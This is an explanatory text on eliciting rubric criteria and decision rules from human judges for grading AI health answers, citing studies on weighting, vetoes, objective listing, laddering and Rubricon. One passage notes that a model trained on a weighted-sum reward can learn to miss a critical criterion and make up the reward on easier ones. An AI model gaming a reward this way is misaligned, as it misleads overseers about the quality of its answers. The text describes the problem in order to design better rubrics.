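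The same is true of conflicts in different contexts. If a judge always prefers the advice for questions about symptoms and the shorter answer for questions of fact, any single weighting will get half the predictions wrong on an equal mixture of the two, whichever criterion gets more weight. Separate weights for each type of question solve the problem, but the elicitor then needs conflicts from both types.

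### Allowing the judge to be undecided

Forcing people to choose in hard cases can distort the recovered weights. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, simulated people with five priorities who sometimes couldn't resolve a conflict but had to answer. Some tossed a coin, some followed their most important priority, and others favoured the option most like themselves. The recovered weights were wrong by 14% to 24% of the largest possible error. The average loss was small because most decisions were nearly as good as those made with the true weights, but the worst decisions lost between 17% and 39% of the value at stake.

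Learning was much faster when the simulated people could say they were undecided. In one setting, about 25 comparisons brought the total error in the weights below 0.05, out of a maximum of 2. A program that allowed only forced choices still had an error of 0.16 after 100 comparisons. An undecided answer helps because it shows that the two sides nearly balance, or that neither matters much. Real people may also say they are undecided to avoid effort, as Flanigan and Si point out, so an elicitor should ask what makes the choice difficult.

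They also show that comparisons can't reveal some priorities at all, because they concern the whole pattern of decisions. For example, a judge of health answers may want advice to see a doctor to be rare enough that readers take it seriously. Whether another answer should include that advice then depends on how many others already do, and you can't learn that from a single pair of answers.

### Criteria that nothing can outweigh

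A veto prevents strengths from making up for a weakness, as they can in an additive score. Large weights can sometimes have the same effect as a veto. If privacy has more weight than all the other pass-or-fail criteria together, an answer that leaks a diagnosis will never beat one that doesn't. *One Gate Is Not Enough* (2026) shows that a high pass mark can also act as a veto. With three criteria scored 0 or 1 and a pass mark of 2.5, an answer that fails any of them scores at most 2 and is rejected.

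A developer could make privacy the only veto by giving it a weight of 10, giving each of five other criteria a weight of 1, and setting the pass mark at 13. An answer that leaks private information would then fail with at most 5 points, and an answer that doesn't would still have to meet at least three of the other criteria to pass.

Without a pass mark, the score still picks a winner when both answers leak. A large weight also fails to imitate a veto if another criterion has no upper limit. If each useful warning earns a point, enough warnings can make up for any leak. And, as with minimum standards, choices alone can't show whether a criterion is a veto or just has a very large weight. For these reasons, Pan and colleagues leave vetoes and strict priorities to separate rules.

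*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that when the training reward is a weighted sum, a response that misses a critical criterion can win back the lost reward by satisfying easier ones. A model can learn to exploit this often. One alternative is to group criteria and give credit only when a response meets every criterion in a group.

The elicitor can ask the judge whether anything could compensate for a fault. *Elicitation of the parameters of a multi-criteria sorting model* (2026) describes such a test, in which the interviewer takes an unacceptable option and asks whether improving its good features further would make it acceptable. For an answer that reveals a diagnosis, the elicitor could ask, "Would you accept this if it were even shorter and clearer?" If the judge says yes, other qualities can outweigh privacy. If the judge would still reject the best answer they can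 imagine that reveals the diagnosis, privacy needs a separate rule.

The opposite question can reveal a veto that applies only in extreme cases. For example, if a judge accepts an answer that is somewhat too long, we can ask whether they would still accept it at ten pages.

For the health judge, the finished rule might look like this:

1. Reject any answer that reveals private details. If both do, reject both.
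2. Count advice about seeing a doctor only when the question concerns symptoms or treatment.
3. If only one answer is medically correct, choose it.
4. Otherwise, compare the remaining criteria using the range of weights that the judge accepts.
5. If different weights in that range pick different winners, record the pair as undecided.

A developer can test the rule by having a program calculate the verdicts and a language model apply the written version to the same pairs. Where the verdicts differ, the wording is probably unclear or the model is applying a preference that isn't in the rule. Those pairs, and the undecided ones, are the most useful to show the judge next.

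## Finding the criteria that comparison missed

A decision rule can only use the criteria on the list. Comparing outputs won't reveal a criterion on which they never differ, or one that the judge forgets to mention, so an elicitor also needs other ways to find criteria.

### Asking before showing any outputs

The decision analyst Ralph Keeney argues that people should work out what they want before they look at their options. Someone who starts with the options tends to think about how those options differ. For example, a judge who first thinks about what health answers are for may mention privacy even if no answer in the sample reveals anything private. *Generating Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2008) cites research by Leon in which people who started from their values formed a fuller picture of the decision than people who started from the options.

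But people also leave a lot out of a list they make unaided. Bond and colleagues asked business students to list everything that mattered to them in a real decision. They then showed the students a master list of about 30 possible objectives and asked which were relevant and which they had already listed in some form.

| Decision | Students | Objectives they called relevant | Already on their own list | Missed |
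|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing an MBA programme | 62 | 13.6 | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| Choosing an executive MBA programme | 70 | 14.3 | 6.6 | 7.7 |
| Choosing a summer internship | 28 | 14.8 | 6.8 | 7.9 |

The students missed more than half of their objectives each time, even though the internship group had a week to think and a reminder halfway through. They also missed important objectives. In the executive group, 35% had not listed the objective they later ranked first. The internship students rated the importance of the objectives they had missed at 6.8 out of 9 on average, compared with 7.4 for those they had listed.

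A master list may suggest objectives that people didn't already have, but the internship students did not call everything important. They gave mentoring other employees, which none of them had mentioned, an average rating of only 2.9. The researchers had included it to check that students were paying attention. The master list also contained near-duplicates, such as improving one's résumé and becoming more attractive to employers, which could inflate the number of omissions. But students could match one of their own objectives to several on the list, and Bond and colleagues think they did so too generously, which would lower that number. The studies didn't test whether a fuller list leads to better decisions.

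Keeney also interviewed 12 executives of a new software company for about an hour each, with prompts about customers, shareholders and other groups. On average, each executive named 36% of the 39 objectives that all 12 produced together. This is weaker evidence of forgetting, because executives with different jobs may have different concerns, but it suggests that an elicitor who wants a profession's criteria should combine several people's lists.

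These omissions are a problem for methods that assume unmentioned features don't matter. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) ask people which of two options they prefer and which features mattered. Their program assumes that the other features were irrelevant to that choice, swaps them between the options, and adds the new pair to the training data with the same preference. In their tests, this helped a reward model learn from fewer comparisons. But suppose a judge prefers a short health answer that warns about warfarin to a longer one that doesn't, and gives only length as the reason. The program would move the warning to the longer answer and still record the short one as better.

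### Prompts that produce a longer list

Asking people to check their list achieves very little. In *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010) had 295 MBA students list their objectives for an internship. The students listed an average of 6.39 objectives, and each then received one of six prompts. All but the first prompt explained that people usually list less than half of their important objectives at first and can add more with some thought.

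| Second prompt | Average number added | Students who added at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Review your list and add anything you missed | 0.55 | 20% |
| Explanation, then "add any" | 2.77 | 88% |
| Explanation, then "add at least three" | 3.08 | 87% |
| Explanation, then "add at least six" | 3.90 | 94% |
| Explanation, then "add at least nine" | 4.87 | 87% |
| Explanation, then four categories to consider | 3.56 | 81% |

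The students rated the added objectives about as highly as the original ones, at 7.23 and 7.28 out of 9, so the higher targets didn't just produce padding. Some additions may have repeated earlier ones in new words. In a smaller study of doctoral students choosing a dissertation topic, each person added 4.5 objectives on average, but these covered only 2.9 more objectives on the master list.

Showing people example criteria may make them miss more of their own. Among 158 students listing their objectives for choosing an MBA programme, those who saw four sample objectives missed 10.8 relevant ones on average, while those who saw none missed 7.9. The examples may have narrowed students' thinking, or students may have left the four samples off their own lists, which alone could explain much of the gap.

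The researchers think people search too narrowly as well as too briefly. Of 78 students who explained why they had missed objectives for choosing a poster, about half said they had focused on too few things. Categories are meant to broaden the search, but in the internship study they added no reliable benefit beyond the explanation.

An elicitor can therefore ask a health judge to list their criteria, explain that most people miss about half, and ask them to double the list, which is roughly the target Bond and colleagues recommend. If the judge gets stuck, the elicitor can suggest thinking about the reader, the reader's family and the reader's doctor in turn. The judge may think of privacy when considering the family, without the elicitor mentioning it.

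### Laddering

Laddering starts from a construct that the judge has already named. Asking why it matters leads to more general values, and asking how it shows leads to more concrete signs. The interviewers in the search-engine study used "why" to get from a simple interface to quicker searching. A ladder from "shorter" might look like this:

| Question | Judge's reply |
|---|---|
| Why does it matter that an answer is shorter? | The reader reaches the important advice sooner |
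| Why does that matter? | They see a doctor in time |
| Why does that matter? | A serious illness gets treated |
| How can you tell that the reader will reach the advice soon? | The warning signs are in the first two sentences |

The judge began with length and arrived at patient safety. The elicitor can now work from that concern to other specific criteria by asking what else might keep a seriously ill reader from getting treatment. The judge may mention false reassurance, such as telling someone that a month-long cough is nothing to worry about, even if no answer in the sample contains this fault.

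Decision analysts distinguish fundamental objectives, which people value for their own sake, from means objectives, which people value as a way to get something else. The same objective can be fundamental for one person and a means for another. Bond and colleagues point out that some people want to learn more only because it may bring a pay rise, while others enjoy the knowledge itself. To find out which kind "shorter" is, the elicitor can ask, "Would you still mind the length if the warning signs came first?" If the judge says no, the rubric should reward early warning signs and leave length out. Otherwise it would penalise a long answer that opens with the warning signs.

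The value at the top of a ladder is seldom useful in a rubric. Almost every judge wants sick people to recover, for example, but nobody can score an answer directly on whether they do. Judges may also invent the reasons they give, as the shoppers did with the stockings. It is sensible to ladder only two or three constructs and to test any new criterion on actual answers before relying on it.

### Free listing and the repertory grid

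Unaided lists are very incomplete, but in the experiment on free elicitation described earlier, people named more attributes when simply asked for them than when they used a repertory grid, and they took less time. In consumer research, *Attribute Elicitation in Marketing Research* (Steenkamp and van Trijp, 1997) compared three elicitation procedures.

*Attribute Elicitation* compared free listing, the grid, and hierarchical dichotomisation, using bathroom tissue and paper towels. In hierarchical dichotomisation, people repeatedly divide products into two groups and say how the groups differ. Free listing was the fastest method, and participants found it the easiest. Hierarchical dichotomisation was the least efficient. The methods did not differ significantly in how abstract the attributes were.

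These results support starting with a free list, as do the similar results Bech-Larsen and Nielsen got from five techniques with vegetable oil. But agreement between methods is a poor guide to how many criteria each one misses, because they may all overlook the same attribute.

### Criteria from the task and its documents

Some requirements already appear in the material an output is supposed to use. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *The Coverage Selection Gap*, generated criteria for due diligence, the checks a company makes before a purchase or merger. They developed their method on 16 tasks and tested it on four others, each with 5 to 17 documents and an expert rubric of 58 to 73 criteria.

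In separate searches, the program went through the contracts clause by clause, followed each person or company from document to document, and checked each stated fact to see whether the finished report should mention it. It also proposed criteria freely and went back over existing ones to restore missing dates and amounts.

The paper gives an example of what such a search can find. A written summary mentions seven retention awards worth $1.85 million, but the accompanying schedule lists six worth $1.775 million. A good report should point this out, but if two reports copied the figure from the summary, a judge who only compared the reports would probably not notice the discrepancy.

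On average, the program's candidates for a task included 87.6% of the experts' criteria. During development, each new way of searching added 6 to 10 percentage points, while generating more criteria with the existing searches added at most 1.5. An elicitor who has run out of ideas should therefore try a new way of searching before repeating an old one.

The large pool was much less useful once the program had to choose criteria from it. The program ranked about 390 candidates per task without seeing the experts' rubric. For comparison, the researchers also chose criteria using the rubric, at each step adding the candidate that matched the most expert criteria not yet covered.

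| Candidates kept | Experts' criteria covered, program's ranking | Experts' criteria covered, chosen with the rubric |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.7% | 44.5% |
| 30 | 24.3% | 81.6% |
| 60 | 34.9% | 87.6% |
| 200 | 72.2% | 87.6% |

The program ranked each candidate criterion by its average similarity to its five nearest neighbours in the pool. This favours criteria that the searches produced many times in slightly different words, so several versions of a common criterion can displace a rare one from the first 60 places. Those places may therefore contain many sensible criteria but few distinct ones.

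The test covered only four tasks, and the model that wrote the criteria also judged which ones matched the experts'. No person checked the matches. With hundreds of candidate criteria per task, even an occasional lenient match could noticeably raise the figure.

For health answers, a developer could look for missed criteria by checking each warning in a medicine's leaflet, or by tracking each drug mentioned in the user's conversation. A privacy policy would supply the rule against revealing private details even if no answer had ever broken it. But criteria found this way don't count as the judge's until the judge accepts them. Reading 390 candidates at ten seconds each would take the judge 65 minutes, so the developer should group similar ones first and show the judge one from each group.

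### Requirements that every answer meets

*Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that also looks for requirements in the user's prompt. A language model splits the prompt into single requirements, such as a word limit or something the user has forbidden. For each requirement, the model must cite an existing criterion that would penalise a response for breaking it. If no criterion covers the requirement, or one covers it only partly, the model writes a new criterion for the gap.

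The instructions tell the model to skip requirements that every plausible response would "trivially satisfy", such as using English when the prompt is in English. This makes sense for ranking, since a criterion that every response meets can't change their order.

It is risky for safety requirements such as the ban on revealing private details, which a future answer may break. The search would probably miss this ban anyway, because its instructions exclude expectations that the prompt doesn't state, and people asking about a cough don't usually tell the chatbot not to reveal private details.

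Rubricon later removes criteria that an evasive or weak response could satisfy. This rule is especially likely to remove prohibitions, because a response that says almost nothing violates none of them. In one example, a user asks about a friend with throat swelling and trouble breathing. The program removed criteria against saying the friend could safely stay at home and against recommending a drive to hospital when an ambulance was available.

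The rubric and a physicians' rubric each ranked eight responses, and removing these and five other criteria from the first rubric raised the correlation between the two rankings from 0.420 to 0.925. Tkachenko and colleagues note that every sample response had satisfied three of the removed criteria. They argue that future responses are unlikely to contain the flaws such criteria check for, and that nobody can list every conceivable failure. Removing the criteria is reasonable for comparing today's leading models, but a developer who is training a new model, or checking answers before patients read them, has more reason to keep them.

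The developer can keep two lists of criteria, one for ranking answers and a short one of safety checks that stays in use even when every answer passes. The safety list has to be short because checkers make mistakes. If 20 independent checks each wrongly fail 1% of safe answers, about 18% of safe answers will fail at least one. So a person or a second model should look at each failure before the system rejects the answer.

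### Criticising one answer at a time

A judge criticising a single answer can notice flaws that a comparison would miss because both answers share them. Rubricon combines single-answer criticism with deliberately bad answers. One model writes the weakest plausible answer that still satisfies every criterion on the current rubric. A second model reads the answer without seeing the rubric and lists its defects. A third turns any defects the rubric doesn't already cover into new criteria. Because the bad answer has to meet the existing criteria, its defects should mostly be ones those criteria don't cover.

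This was the most productive step in the first round of refinement. Across four benchmarks, it raised the average correlation with expert-rubric rankings from 0.362 to 0.388 and lengthened the average rubric by about four criteria. Searching the prompt for requirements had left the average correlation at 0.362. A further step, in which a model writes the best response it can under the rubric and a reviewer looks for what is still missing, raised it to 0.395. These gains are modest, and new criteria can make a rubric worse. On a question about getting the anaesthetic lidocaine in a Nigerian village, the correlation fell from 0.632 to 0.531 after the program added ten criteria, then rose to 0.682 after it removed some of the new and old ones.

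The method also suits a human judge. Suppose the list so far contains "correct", "plainly worded", "short" and "says when to see a doctor". A model could write an answer about a cough that meets all four criteria but cites a leaflet that doesn't exist and mentions the user's sister's depression. If the judge is asked "What is wrong with this answer?", they will probably object to the mention of the sister's depression and may check the leaflet. Each objection that the list doesn't cover is a candidate criterion.

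Rubricon's reviewer ignores general style and tone, but an elicitor who wants to learn a person's taste should let them complain about anything. A bad answer can contain only the faults its writer thinks of, so it helps to have a different model write the second bad answer. A strong objection to a fault doesn't show how often that fault occurs in real answers, and the same is true when flaws are planted in a comparison.

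### An order of work for a small budget

The order of these methods matters because some give the judge more ideas than others. Someone who has read 40 possible criteria can no longer produce an independent list. Bond and colleagues advise people to write their own list before they see anyone else's, and a session should likewise start with the questions that suggest the least. One hour with a health judge could go as follows.

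1. **Ten minutes: the judge's own list.** Ask for it before showing any answers. Then explain that people usually miss about half and ask the judge to double it, using categories only if they get stuck.
2. **Twenty minutes: comparisons.** Show about six pairs, following the protocol for wording comparisons. Choose pairs that differ in several ways, since the judge has probably already listed the most obvious criteria.
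3. **Five minutes: laddering.** Ask "why" about two constructs that sound like matters of style, then ask what else would serve the same purpose.
4. **Ten minutes: bad answers.** Show two, one at a time, that meet every criterion found so far. A model can write them while the judge takes a break.
5. **Ten minutes: criteria from documents.** Prepare these beforehand, remove any that the judge has already named, and show no more than 40. Mix in two or three that hardly anyone would care about. If the judge accepts those too, they are probably agreeing with everything.
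6. **Five minutes: sorting.** For each serious criterion, ask, "Would you reject an answer for this alone?" If so, put it on the list of safety checks, even if every answer so far has passed.

As with elicited and supplied constructs, the elicitor should record which step produced each criterion.

If the developer has only 20 minutes, the best choice is probably the first step, two comparisons and one bad answer, because they need little preparation and elicit criteria in different ways. With a second hour, the developer should consider interviewing another judge if the rubric is meant to represent a profession. If it is meant to represent one person, seeing the same judge again on another day is better, with new answers and a part of the documents that nobody has searched yet.
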